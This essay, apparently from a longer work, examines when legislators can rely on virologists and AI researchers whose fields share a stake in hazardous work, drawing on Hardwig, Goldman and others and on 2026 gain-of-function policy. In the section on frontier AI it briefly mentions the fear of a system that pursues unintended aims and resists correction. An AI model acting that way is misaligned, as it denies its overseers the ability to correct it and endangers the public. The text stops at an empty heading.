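# Deferring to technical communities that share a stake in hazardous work

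## What outsiders ask of virologists and AI researchers

Legislators sometimes have to decide whether a line of research is safe enough to continue. They can seldom judge its dangers themselves, so they ask the people who understand the work. In a few fields, nearly all of those people also make a living from it. Two such fields are virology, where some researchers run experiments on how viruses spread, and artificial intelligence. In both, some practitioners believe a mistake could kill a great many people who had no part in the work.

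Philosophers call the legislator's position epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person for a belief because one lacks the evidence or the training to judge that evidence. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that nobody can avoid relying on experts in this way, and that doing so means trusting their character as well as their competence. Virologists and AI researchers are a hard case for his argument because most members of each field have an interest in the hazardous work continuing. This shared stake is a profession-wide conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money or career, risks distorting members' professional judgement.

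Congress now faces a decision about whether to regulate gain-of-function research by law. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, bars federal agencies from funding what officials call dangerous gain-of-function research. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical science, presented this as the first explicit ban. The ban covers only federal money, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work by American organisations would take a new statute. Senator Rand Paul had already reintroduced a bipartisan bill to regulate the field, as Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight* reported.

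Legislators are getting conflicting advice. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious-disease and biosafety experts warn that the new limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In *Lawmakers Must Pass The Risky Research Review Act*, the campaign group Biosafety Now dismisses critics of Paul's bill as a tiny fraction of biomedical researchers, who make viruses more dangerous "for a living". That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about preparedness, and Biosafety Now has its own cause to advance.

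### The work and the feared harm

In transmissibility research, scientists study what lets a virus spread between hosts, sometimes by making it spread more easily. The work is meant to show which changes help an animal virus pass between people, so that health authorities can watch for those changes in the wild and start on vaccines sooner. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, credit the work with supplying such warning signs and helping researchers choose targets for treatments.

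The best-known examples are two NIH-funded projects published in 2012, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Fouchier described his team's virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, the World Health Organization recorded 939 human cases of H5N1 between January 2003 and November 2024, nearly half of them fatal, though some experts think estimates of the virus's fatality rate are too high. The toll has stayed small because H5N1 spreads poorly between people.

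People usually call these experiments gain-of-function research. The term literally means any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of that work threatens nobody. Scientists use it to develop vaccines and to make viruses that attack cancer cells. In policy debates the term mostly means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, but people dispute where that narrower category begins. ASBMB, the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, described a clash in which Senator Paul and Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious-disease official, disagreed about whether the same experiments counted. "No one agrees on what it is," the philosopher Nicholas Evans told the society. The 2026 policy was meant to settle the dispute with a list of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, and a requirement that the research also be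 capable of causing serious harm to society. One of its examples of such harm is an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system falters.

An outbreak could start by accident or on purpose. Warmbrod and colleagues recount that critics first worried about someone stealing a modified virus or recreating it from a published paper, and that accidental escape later became the main concern. Accidents happen even in good laboratories. Undark cites a count in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, in the first two decades of this century. An infection that stops with the laboratory worker is a workplace injury, but if the virus passes easily from person to person, nearly all the later victims would be people outside the field. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay in The New Atlantis,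 raises the possibility that experiments meant to prepare the world for a bird flu pandemic made one more likely.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build most of them. Engineers train a system by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting its numerical settings, often many billions of them, until its output improves. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks such as writing software. Because nobody programs these abilities directly, developers often learn what a system can do only by testing it. Similarly, Warmbrod and colleagues point out that virologists cannot know exactly what an experiment on viral evolution will produce until they run it.

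AI developers hope for benefits such as faster science, better medicine and cheaper skilled work. The main fears are that people might misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks or build a weapon, or that developers might lose control of a system that pursues aims they never intended and resists correction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are, but as with an escaped virus, few of the people harmed would be AI researchers.

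The two fields also overlap in AI-assisted biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. The 2026 policy nonetheless exempts purely computational biology in most cases and orders a group of agencies to monitor it.

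### How the government gets advice, and how AI companies pay

For two decades, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has advised the US government on biological research open to misuse. The board's 2004 charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, defines this as research with a legitimate scientific purpose that someone could turn into a threat to public health or national security. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who may come from microbiology and medicine but also from law enforcement, ethics or the general public. The board can only make recommendations. It asked for a halt to publication of the two ferret studies while it looked into the security risk, and both papers later appeared in full.

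Two details of the arrangement bear on how independent the advice is. NIH, which has historically funded the American research of most concern, also provides the board's staff, and an NIH employee approves the agenda of every meeting. And under the charter, a member with a conflict of interest sits out the vote on that issue. Recusal works well enough when one member's own grant is under discussion, but it does little about an interest that every virologist on the board shares. The board is also much smaller in practice than on paper. NIH lists five voting members and no meetings since November 2024, and the charter runs for two years from April 2024 unless renewed.

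The 2026 policy adds a separate review body for proposals that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Each research institution proposing such work must also form a panel of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, none of whom may have a conflict "with research under their review". That wording would exclude a collaborator on the project, but not obviously a virologist at the same institution who hopes to propose something similar next year.

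AI researchers have a different sort of stake in their work, and much of it is not salary. Many hold shares, or rights to shares, in the company that employs them. A company typically promises a new employee shares that the employee comes to own in stages over several years. Someone who leaves early gives up the shares they don't yet own. The shares may come to be worth far more than the salary if the company prospers, or nothing if it fails.

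Employees of a company listed on a stock exchange can sell their shares on any trading day. A private company has no such market and usually restricts private sales, so an employee can own valuable shares and still lack the cash to buy a house. To let employees sell, the company or a group of outside investors may make a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares at a fixed price during a set period, often with a cap on how many each person may sell. For example, if an engineer owns 10,000 shares, the price is $50, and the cap is 2,000 shares, the engineer can receive $100,000 before tax and keep 8,000 shares. A law that delayed the company's next system could still make those remaining shares worth less.

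Virologists have nothing comparable to sell. The few laboratories involved have grants, staff and careers at stake. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the gain-of-function work of most concern.

### Three questions inside "is it safe?"

A legislator who asks an expert whether a line of research is safe is asking how the research works, how likely it is to cause harm, and whether the risk is worth taking. The expert may be well equipped to answer one of these questions but no better equipped than the legislator to answer another.

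Practitioners are most credible about how their work is done. A virologist can explain what an experiment is meant to find out and what keeps the virus from escaping the lab. An AI researcher can explain how a company tests a system before release.

Likelihood is harder to judge, even for people with excellent training. Undark asked Troy Sutton, a virologist who studies how flu becomes contagious, whether the two ferret viruses could have caused an outbreak had they escaped. "That's the million-dollar question," he replied. He considers spread among ferrets a sign of increased risk, but some viruses that pass between ferrets do not pass between people. Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, noted that Fouchier's airborne virus was milder than the natural one and that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. Imperiale agreed that a virus may become milder as it becomes more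 contagious, but added that nobody can assume it always will. None of the three offered a number. Much of the information needed to estimate one lies outside virology, such as how often laboratory staff make mistakes, how quickly a city would notice an outbreak, and whether anyone would want to steal the virus. Biosafety specialists, epidemiologists and intelligence officers know more about those things than virologists do.

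Two prominent experts disagreed about whether the risk is worth taking. Fauci held that the public-health benefit of publishing the ferret studies in full "far outweighs the potential risks." Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thinks gain-of-function experiments on highly dangerous strains are justifiable only in narrow circumstances. Part of their disagreement is factual, since Lipsitch doubts that changes seen in a laboratory tell us much about what viruses will do in nature. But technical skill alone cannot settle the question, because it is also partly about values. Suppose, using invented figures, everyone agreed that a research programme carried a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and that the knowledge it produced would save 1,500 lives in an average year. The expected loss is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1,000 lives a year,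 so on average the programme saves 500 more people a year than it kills. One person might approve the programme on that basis. Another might refuse because the people who would die never agreed to the risk, or because a single catastrophe of that size seems worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

In practice, the questions of worth and likelihood overlap. The drafters of the 2026 policy answered the first by declaring that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstances", but left the second largely to specialists. They defined a project as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". A one-in-a-thousand chance is trivial if the outcome is a spoiled experiment but not if it is a pandemic, so the expert who applies the test also has to judge how bad the outcome would be.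 The scientist seeking the grant applies the test first, and must attest in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy. The new review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

### Deferring and consulting

Deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's judgement in place of one's own, while consulting an expert means weighing that judgement alongside other evidence. Suppose a virologist tells a committee that an escape from the laboratory is very unlikely to start an outbreak. A legislator who defers accepts this and votes accordingly. A legislator who consults asks what the estimate is based on, looks at the accident record, and puts the same question to an epidemiologist who does not run such experiments. The second legislator may still come to agree with the virologist, but these inquiries could also have led to a different conclusion.

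Deferring is often sensible, and nobody has time to consult on everything. It can also be partial. A legislator might defer to virologists on how an experiment works, consult them alongside others on the chance of an accident, and keep the decision about whether the risk is worth taking, which voters elected the legislator to make. Warmbrod and colleagues, who defend much of the research, come close to this division. They give ethicists, policy makers and the public a say, but insist that technical expertise is critical to understanding and reducing the risks. Lipsitch told Undark that some virologists' published commentaries treat the matter as one for virologists to settle and tell the public to stay out. That is an opponent's summary, but the position he describes would amount to deference on all three questions.

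Outsiders need more information to consult experts than to defer to them, because they can't weigh a conclusion given without the reasoning behind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the health department share key information from its risk reviews of pathogen research with researchers, Congress and the public. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

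Outsiders still need practitioners, who know their work best, including things that no published paper records, such as which safety steps people skip when they are busy and which test results surprised the team. A committee that refused to hear anyone with a grant or a shareholding would lose most of that knowledge. But a stake in the work may affect which facts experts mention unprompted, and which way they lean when the evidence would support either a worrying estimate or a comfortable one.

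## Why laypeople depend on experts, and what that trust rests on

Everyone routinely relies on other people's knowledge, as a legislator does when taking a virologist's word about a virus. Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence himself: that cigarettes cause lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is short and much of the evidence makes sense only to people with special training.

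Hardwig proposed that people can have good reasons for a belief without having evidence for it, provided that someone else has the evidence. He rejected the view that a belief is rational only if the believer has evidence for it, because he thought its consequences absurd. By that standard, most of what an educated person believes is irrational, and the problem gets worse as a society learns more, because each person can master a smaller share of what is known.

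### The argument for deferring

Hardwig called the expert A, the layperson B and the claim p. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A has inquired into p and has good reasons, meaning evidence, to believe it.
2. B does not have this evidence, and may be unable to obtain it, judge it or even understand it.
3. B does have good reasons to believe that A has made the inquiry, and therefore that A has good reasons to believe p.
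4. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B has good reasons to believe p.
5. B's own judgement about p is less informed than A's, so B would reason worse by overruling A than by accepting what A says.
6. B should therefore defer to A about p.

When B believes p on A's word, B's reason is odd because it concerns A rather than p. Suppose A has measured how often a virus passes between ferrets. B's learning that A has done this doesn't change the strength of the case that the virus spreads. Hardwig added that a chain of people who each believe p on someone else's word must end with somebody who has the evidence. He also concluded that if another expert has evidence against p, only A's evidence can counter it, not B's confidence in A. By the same reasoning, a hundred senators who believe a virologist add nothing to the virologist's case.

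Hardwig defined an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, not as someone whose views are true. Often nobody can say whose view is true, but outsiders can usually find out who has done the work. Such an expert may still be wrong. Hardwig claimed only that where long inquiry helps to settle a question, the expert is less likely than other people to be mistaken, and the expert's mistakes are likely to be smaller. In hazardous research, long inquiry plainly helps to settle how a virus enters a cell, but it is much less clear that it helps anyone estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

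Hardwig listed four ways in which a layperson may be unable to check an expert's claim. The layperson may not have carried out the inquiry behind it, may lack the competence to do so, perhaps permanently, may be unable to judge whether the expert's evidence is good, or may not understand the evidence or how it supports the claim. Hardwig gave himself as an example. He could follow studies of how the mass media affect voters but could not judge their methods, and after a losing struggle with freshman calculus, he doubted that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity. He also quoted Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagined a layperson let loose in an observatory. This person would probably damage the instruments, and if they got a result that contradicted astronomy, they would be right to assume they had made a mistake.

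A senator's staff might learn to read a virology paper and follow its main argument. But they will not acquire the training before a vote to judge whether the experimenters used enough ferrets, or whether a flaw in the method produced a reassuring result.

People can learn enough to judge experts for themselves in a few subjects, but anyone who tried this with every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig traced the ideal of intellectual independence to Immanuel Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, and called it romantic. A patient who asks several physicians which cardiologist is best still depends on the physicians. Hardwig thought asking was worthwhile anyway, and even a patient who ends up with one of the lesser cardiologists gets a better-informed opinion than his or her own.

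### Experts depend on one another too

Scientists also take most of their knowledge on trust. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. It ran three and a half pages and reported on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places searched more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. One of those groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

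No single person could have done this, and Hardwig observed that many coauthors would not know how a given number in such an article was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that the results might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig offered two ways to describe what the team had achieved and left the choice to his readers. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows it. In both cases, nobody on the team could vouch for the whole result from personal knowledge.

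If this counts as knowledge, it seems arbitrary to call a layperson irrational for relying on experts. But physicists on the same team are better able than legislators to check the work they rely on. Rolin's *Trust in Science* uses Susann Wagenknecht's distinction between translucent and opaque dependence, which she drew from her study of research groups. Dependence is translucent when someone has the skill to do a colleague's work but has left it to the colleague, and opaque when someone lacks the skill. An experimentalist who doubts another group's photographs can ask to see them and will know what to look for, while a legislator would learn nothing from them.

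Hardwig held that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as the expert. They may raise objections, and one may even be devastating, but only a person with the expert's training can tell whether it is. A layperson may have to accept that an objection fails "even though it still seems good to him." When the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, form one on an admittedly nonrational basis.

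Hardwig's account leaves little room for consulting experts without deferring to them. If a legislator compares a virologist's estimate with the accident record and decides that the virologist is too optimistic, the legislator has, on this account, overruled a better judge. The exception is when the accident record belongs to another field, such as biosafety. Hardwig limited his argument to claims for which there is evidence, so it gives experts no special authority over how much risk the public should bear, insofar as that depends on values.

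### When a layperson may refuse

Hardwig allowed one kind of exception. A layperson may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert's interest in the outcome has prejudiced the testimony. The expert may be acting in bad faith, for example by lying, or by denying a mistake to protect a claim to special competence. The expert may also be covering for peers or giving way to pressure from others in the field. Such charges are ad hominem, meaning they concern the speaker and not the claim, and people often dismiss them as bad reasoning. Hardwig insisted that they "are not always fallacious" and that the exception is often important.

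Hardwig also noticed that these charges do more damage when an expert is talking to a layperson than to colleagues. Colleagues can test the argument, so they need not care much about the speaker's motives. If one of them is biased or dishonest, he wrote, the others will find out. A layperson can only choose whether to accept the argument, and so has to pay attention to who is making it.

An expert's stake in an experiment can make their assurance that it is safe much weaker evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose a legislator thinks an experiment is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A disinterested expert would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. If this expert says it is safe, the legislator should be 90 per cent confident that it is. Now suppose the expert's laboratory depends on the experiment, and that such an expert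 would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The legislator should then be only about 61 per cent confident (95 ÷ 155). A colleague who has read the protocol and the data can judge the experiment from those, so the expert's motives matter less. But a colleague who shares the expert's stake may be less motivated to read them.

A layperson who refuses to defer still doesn't know what to believe instead. The expert's interest is not evidence that the experiment is dangerous, and in the example the legislator still ends up slightly more confident than before. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief is also less useful to a legislator than to a private person, because existing law determines whether the experiment goes ahead while the legislator withholds judgment.

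Nor can the exception cover everyone who makes a living from expertise. The mechanic who told Hardwig that his carburettor needed rebuilding presumably hoped to do the work. If that were enough to justify refusal, people could refuse to defer to almost any expert they pay, and the rule would be empty. Hardwig's exception applies only if the interest has prejudiced the testimony. The layperson can usually discover the interest but not whether it has had that effect, and so must rely on a general idea of how far interests of that kind bend judgement. Whether that idea is right is a question for psychologists rather than philosophers.

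### The traits that trust requires

In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig asked what an expert must be like for this reliance to work. He mostly discussed scientists who rely on one another, but he added a case from mathematics, where one might expect a lone reader could check everything. In 1984 Louis de Branges proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a problem about complex functions open since 1916. He drew on a colleague's computer calculations and on an inequality that two other mathematicians had already proved.

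Hardwig now called the fourth step of his earlier argument the principle of testimony. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) sets out Hardwig's defence of it. Someone who rejects the principle must say either that nobody knows anything in a field with too much evidence for one person, or that people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence. Hardwig found both options implausible. A third option is that only groups know things, but as Rolin reads him, Hardwig thought individuals would need the principle even then.

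Kappel is puzzled that Hardwig thought the principle controversial. Applied to knowledge, it follows from assumptions that most philosophers accept. Nobody can know something false, so if B knows that A knows p, B can infer that p is true, and thereby knows it too. Kappel adds that this inference doesn't require trust, since B already knows that the expert has good reasons. He concludes that Hardwig had a harder case in mind, in which B lacks enough evidence that A has done the work properly, has no evidence that A hasn't, and accepts A's word anyway. Whether B's belief is well founded then depends on whether A is in fact trustworthy.

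Rolin reports that Hardwig thought a trustworthy expert must be honest, competent, conscientious, and capable of epistemic self-assessment. Experts must be honest both about believing a claim and about having good reasons for it. Competence means knowing what would count as good reasons in the field, and epistemic self-assessment means being able to judge how much one knows and how reliable that knowledge is. Hardwig did not consider competence itself a character trait, but he thought it depended on character, since becoming knowledgeable and keeping up with a field take self-discipline and persistence.

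An honest person can misjudge how reliable their own judgements are and never notice. A virologist might say "I am 99 per cent sure" on 100 occasions and be wrong on 20 of them. If each statement truthfully reported how sure the virologist felt, a listener watching for signs of lying would find none. The virologist may also be knowledgeable and careful in the laboratory, and lack only an accurate sense of how often such judgements are wrong.

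The same thing can happen when experts stray outside their subject without realising it. A virologist who knows that a laboratory's containment is excellent may also say that an escape could not start an outbreak, but that depends on cities and hospitals as well as viruses. Troy Sutton avoided this when he left open whether the ferret viruses could have caused an outbreak.

Kappel's own definition of a trustworthy source is shorter than Hardwig's, requiring only that the person can reliably settle questions in a given domain and sincerely reports his or her beliefs about them. An expert could meet both conditions and still mislead people by misjudging where the domain ends, so Hardwig's longer list seems better suited to experts who advise legislators. Hardwig's list also shows where a conflict of interest could do harm without making anyone dishonest. A researcher who would never lie to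 protect a grant may still overestimate the arguments for going ahead.

Some people are uncomfortable with the idea that science depends on virtue. The Institute of Medicine's *Trust, Honesty, and the Authority of Science* (1995) does not routinely credit scientists and physicians with any special virtue, and doubts that many modern scientists would want to be known as moral paragons. But Hardwig's list is fairly modest. A scientist can be vain, stingy and unkind to relatives and still have all four traits at work.

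### What experts owe to people who never consulted them

The layperson discussed so far chooses to consult an expert, and by deferring gives the expert a form of power and becomes vulnerable. In *Toward an Ethics of Expertise* (1994), Hardwig pointed out that experts' opinions also often affect people who never asked for those opinions and may not even accept them as expertise. Hardwig wrote that expert opinion alters many lives without people's knowledge, "much less their consent".

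This describes hazardous research better than it describes a visit to the doctor. A legislator who relies on a virologist chose to ask for advice and can ask further questions. The people who would catch an escaped virus never consulted the virologist, and most of them live outside the legislator's constituency.

Hardwig held professions, not just individual experts, responsible for how they use their position. According to the abstract of *Toward an ethics of expertise*, professionals receive power, respect, prestige and above-average incomes, and if they deserve these, it is largely because of their special knowledge and how they use it. Their special responsibilities come mainly from the position their presumed expertise gives them. If so, a profession would seem to have a duty to make sure its members have the expertise they are presumed to have. Members would have to correct colleagues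 who claim too much and tell outsiders the limits of the field's knowledge, even if this might cost the field money.

Scientific claims always involve some uncertainty, and experts cannot explain all of it to the public, so they have to decide which doubts are small enough to leave out. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas argues that they have a duty to consider what would happen if they were wrong. She compares an expert to a person who shouts "Fire!" in a building. Shouting without good grounds may cause injuries in the rush to get out, but the warning may come too late if the person waits for certainty. She also argues that experts accept public money and status, and cannot then refuse the responsibilities that come with affecting society.

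Douglas limits the role of values so that experts can't use them to justify slanting the evidence. Experts may use values to weigh how much an uncertainty matters, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a virologist might be unsure whether a modified strain could spread among people. Wrongly calling it harmless could kill many people, while wrongly calling it dangerous might delay a study by a year. The virologist should therefore want stronger evidence before calling the strain harmless than before calling it dangerous. A stake in the work gives the virologist the opposite incentive, because much of the harm from a false alarm would be to the virologist's own project, while most of the harm from false reassurance would be to strangers.

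### Can incentives replace good character?

Laypeople rarely know an expert well enough to judge his or her character. A rival view, which Rolin calls the self-interest account of trust, holds that they don't need to. If scientists who cheat or cut corners usually get caught and suffer for it, self-interest will keep scientists reliable, and outsiders need only be confident that the system of detection and punishment works.

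Michel Blais gave an early version of this argument in "Epistemic Tit for Tat" (1987), a reply to Hardwig's first paper. He used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two researchers who deal with each other only once may each do best by cheating. If they expect to deal with each other many times, each can cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate when the other cheats. Cheaters then lose more from the end of cooperation than they gain by cheating, so even selfish researchers have a reason to be honest.

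In his 1991 paper, Hardwig replied that science often fails to meet the conditions for this. Kappel summarises the objections as being that researchers catch cheats too rarely and that the same people interact too few times. Hardwig also doubted that regulations and other safeguards detect or prevent fraud well enough to make up for these problems. Even a harsh penalty may not deter fraud if detection is rare. If a fabricated result would bring a purely selfish researcher a benefit of 1, and exposure a loss of 20, the researcher will fabricate results whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 20. Hardwig accepted that better institutions could reduce the need to rely on character, but thought they could never remove it, because "There are no 'people-proof' institutions."

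Jonathan Adler thought this too pessimistic. Kappel cites his 1994 article, and later work by Alvin Goldman, for the view that scientists often have better evidence of one another's trustworthiness than Hardwig supposed. If they do, Hardwig's argument is somewhat weaker, even where incentives are imperfect.

Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, describes a group of philosophers, including Goldman, who accept that scientists want reputation, credit and funding but argue that they can still produce objective science if their community has the right structure. Helen Longino, who also locates objectivity in the community, argues that criticism from different points of view limits the influence of any one scientist's preferences. On this approach, outsiders can trust the results without thinking any individual scientist is especially honest. But this depends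 on the critics having different biases, and a shared stake may give them the same one.

Frost-Arnold doesn't think self-interest can explain everything that makes science work. Scientists also act from a sense of duty, and they share materials, equipment and informal technical advice in ways that are hard to explain as calculated exchange. Her main example is the community of fruit fly researchers in the early twentieth century, whose achievements she attributes partly to trust. She also uses cases of fraud in cloning research to argue that science succeeds partly by balancing trust with distrust, and competition with cooperation.

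In a 2013 article that Rolin summarises, Frost-Arnold challenges the self-interest account's assumptions that untrustworthy behaviour will always be detected and then punished. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original, significant, clear and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the research. Closer monitoring might even backfire, because some scientists would take it as disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations. Universities and journal editors can enforce discipline only locally, and often cannot do even that. Frost-Arnold notes that many scientists, especially junior ones, therefore look for evidence of a potential collaborator's character before agreeing to work together.

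Rolin also reports an argument by Torsten Wilholt that would apply even if all fraud were detected. Like Douglas, Wilholt thinks scientists make moral judgements when they decide how much uncertainty to accept. Trusting scientists therefore partly means trusting them to make those judgements well. Punishing fraud does little to ensure that they do, because a scientist who accepts too much risk on other people's behalf has not committed fraud.

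The self-interest account has trouble with poor self-assessment for a similar reason. The threat of punishment discourages lying, but it does not help experts who sincerely believe they are right. Institutions could record experts' predictions and reward accuracy. That would work for weather forecasts, where the forecaster learns the answer the next day, but large disasters from hazardous research are too rare to reveal much about who predicts them well.

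Rolin concludes that incentives and character support each other, and that outsiders can reasonably look for evidence of both. This seems right, and Hardwig partly conceded it when he allowed that reforms can help. But evidence about incentives is easier to get. A legislator can find out who funds a laboratory or whether a witness owns shares, while learning whether the witness is conscientious might take years of working together. Legislators will therefore tend to rely on incentives, which are reassuring only if they reward accuracy. If an expert gains from one particular answer, that is a reason to trust the answer less.

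### Trust without blindness

Hardwig acknowledged that people who rely on experts are in a sense blind, because someone else holds the reasons that support their beliefs. Goldman objected that the trust itself need not be blind. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), he argued that laypeople can often gather evidence about experts, such as their track records, credentials and interests, even when they cannot follow the evidence about the subject. The two disagree about how much laypeople can learn this way. Hardwig had already accepted that people could ask around and consider an expert's motives, but he thought their questions would expose only the more obvious quacks.

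Kappel takes a position between the two. He treats trust as a disposition to accept what a source reports, which does not require a prior belief that the source is trustworthy. Such trust can produce knowledge only if the source is trustworthy and the trust is discriminating, meaning that the person tends to trust good sources and not just anyone. The trust must also respond to defeaters, which are evidence that gives a reason to withdraw it. For example, a legislator might learn that a virologist's estimates are usually unreliable, that this estimate contains an arithmetic error, or that other evidence shows the conclusion to be false. If this evidence is strong enough, the legislator is no longer justified in believing the virologist.

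Kappel suspects that a social system often distinguishes trustworthy experts from untrustworthy ones on laypeople's behalf, in ways they may know nothing about. Patients rarely check whether their surgeon is qualified, because the hospital has done so. Similarly, a legislator who relies on an advisory board relies on whoever chose its members. This screening makes Hardwig's demand more practical, but the legislator has no further protection if those who chose the board come from the same field as its members or share that field's interests.

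Wagenknecht found that even scientists seldom accept a claim on trust alone. According to Rolin's summary of her work, their trust comes in degrees, and they supplement it by questioning colleagues and checking whether the answers fit what they already know. They usually end up with a partial understanding of the evidence and some confidence in the person making the claim. A legislator can do a weaker version of this, for example by asking a virologist which finding would change their mind and then asking someone else whether anyone has looked for it.

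Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, questions whether scientists need to trust one another. He defines trusting a colleague as assuming that they have good reasons for what they report. Relying on a colleague requires assuming only that they can report on the basis of good reasons and are trying to. Machery compares this to a baseball manager who puts a player in the line-up without assuming that the player will hit the ball, since even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who admits to being unsure, then ask the next person they meet.

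The distinction matters to Machery because scientists sometimes discover that their trust was a mistake. He quotes a senior researcher who stopped checking a junior colleague's original data after exciting early results, and later learned that the colleague had made the data up. If science required trust, she would have to give up research or go on trusting without justification. Machery says she can rely on her collaborators without trusting them, provided she has real indications of their competence and intentions.

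Machery sets aside what attitude the public should take, but legislators could adopt something close to his idea of reliance. Reliance is more like consulting an expert than deferring to one, because by itself it supports only the belief that what the expert says might be true. That is enough for a hiker, who can turn back after a wrong turn. It is less helpful to a legislator, who needs to know how likely the expert is to be right when deciding whether to permit an experiment that could start a pandemic.

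An expert's motives matter even when laypeople rely on the expert without assuming goodwill. Machery allows that people may try to give well-founded reports out of self-interest or habit as well as goodwill, as a researcher who wants a reputation for accuracy might. But the listener still needs some indication that the expert is trying to report what the evidence supports. An expert who stands to lose a laboratory or a large shareholding may be trying to do that or to keep the work going, and in many cases will sincerely believe that the two are the same.

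## What changes when a whole field shares the stake

A legislator who distrusts one virologist because of a pending grant can ask another. This works well if the second virologist has no stake in the answer. But if most of the field wants the work to continue, the second opinion may lean the same way as the first, and so may any others. Hardwig expected colleagues to detect a biased expert, and much of the advice philosophers have since given laypeople also relies on colleagues in some way.

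### Conflicts of interest, fraud and conviction

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. For an expert advising a legislature on hazardous work, it is an accurate account of the risks. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to students and colleagues. The committee considered most of them legitimate and objected only when they outweigh the primary interest. It found it reasonable for rules to focus on money, which is easier to measure than ambition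 but not necessarily more corrupting.

On this definition, a virologist whose grant depends on an experiment has a conflict of interest even if they estimate its dangers accurately. The committee thought that a conflict is a fact about someone's situation, and that outsiders can rarely establish motives anyway. It therefore thought that the common reply to an accusation, that money would never sway the accused, missed the point. Other people accused of a conflict ask outsiders to ignore their finances and judge their results, which most of the people a decision affects can't do. Those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred.

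Fraud differs from a conflict of interest because it requires deceit, and most people with a conflict never deceive anyone. The committee noted that once an interest has distorted someone's judgement, the problem may have become malpractice or scientific misconduct, which calls for different procedures.

Sincere belief in the value of the work is different from a financial interest in it. A virologist may believe, rightly or wrongly, that transmissibility research saves lives, and would still believe it without a grant. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people choose careers they believe in. Suppose 100 students consider entering a field, and 30 decide that the work is too dangerous and go elsewhere. The other 70 will agree that the risks are acceptable before anyone has paid them. An outsider who surveys the field will find unanimous agreement, because the survey misses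 the 30 who stayed away.

Members of a field can compete fiercely and still share a stake in its hazardous work. Engineers at two AI companies may want to beat each other to the next product, and each group would be pleased to show that the other's test results were wrong. But if legislators halted the training of frontier systems, both groups could lose. Rivalry therefore gives outsiders some protection against false claims about whose work is better, but much less against false claims that the work as a whole is safe.

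The National Academies committee held that a conflict is less serious when independent colleagues with no conflicts of their own review the expert's decisions. A field with a shared stake has few such reviewers.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

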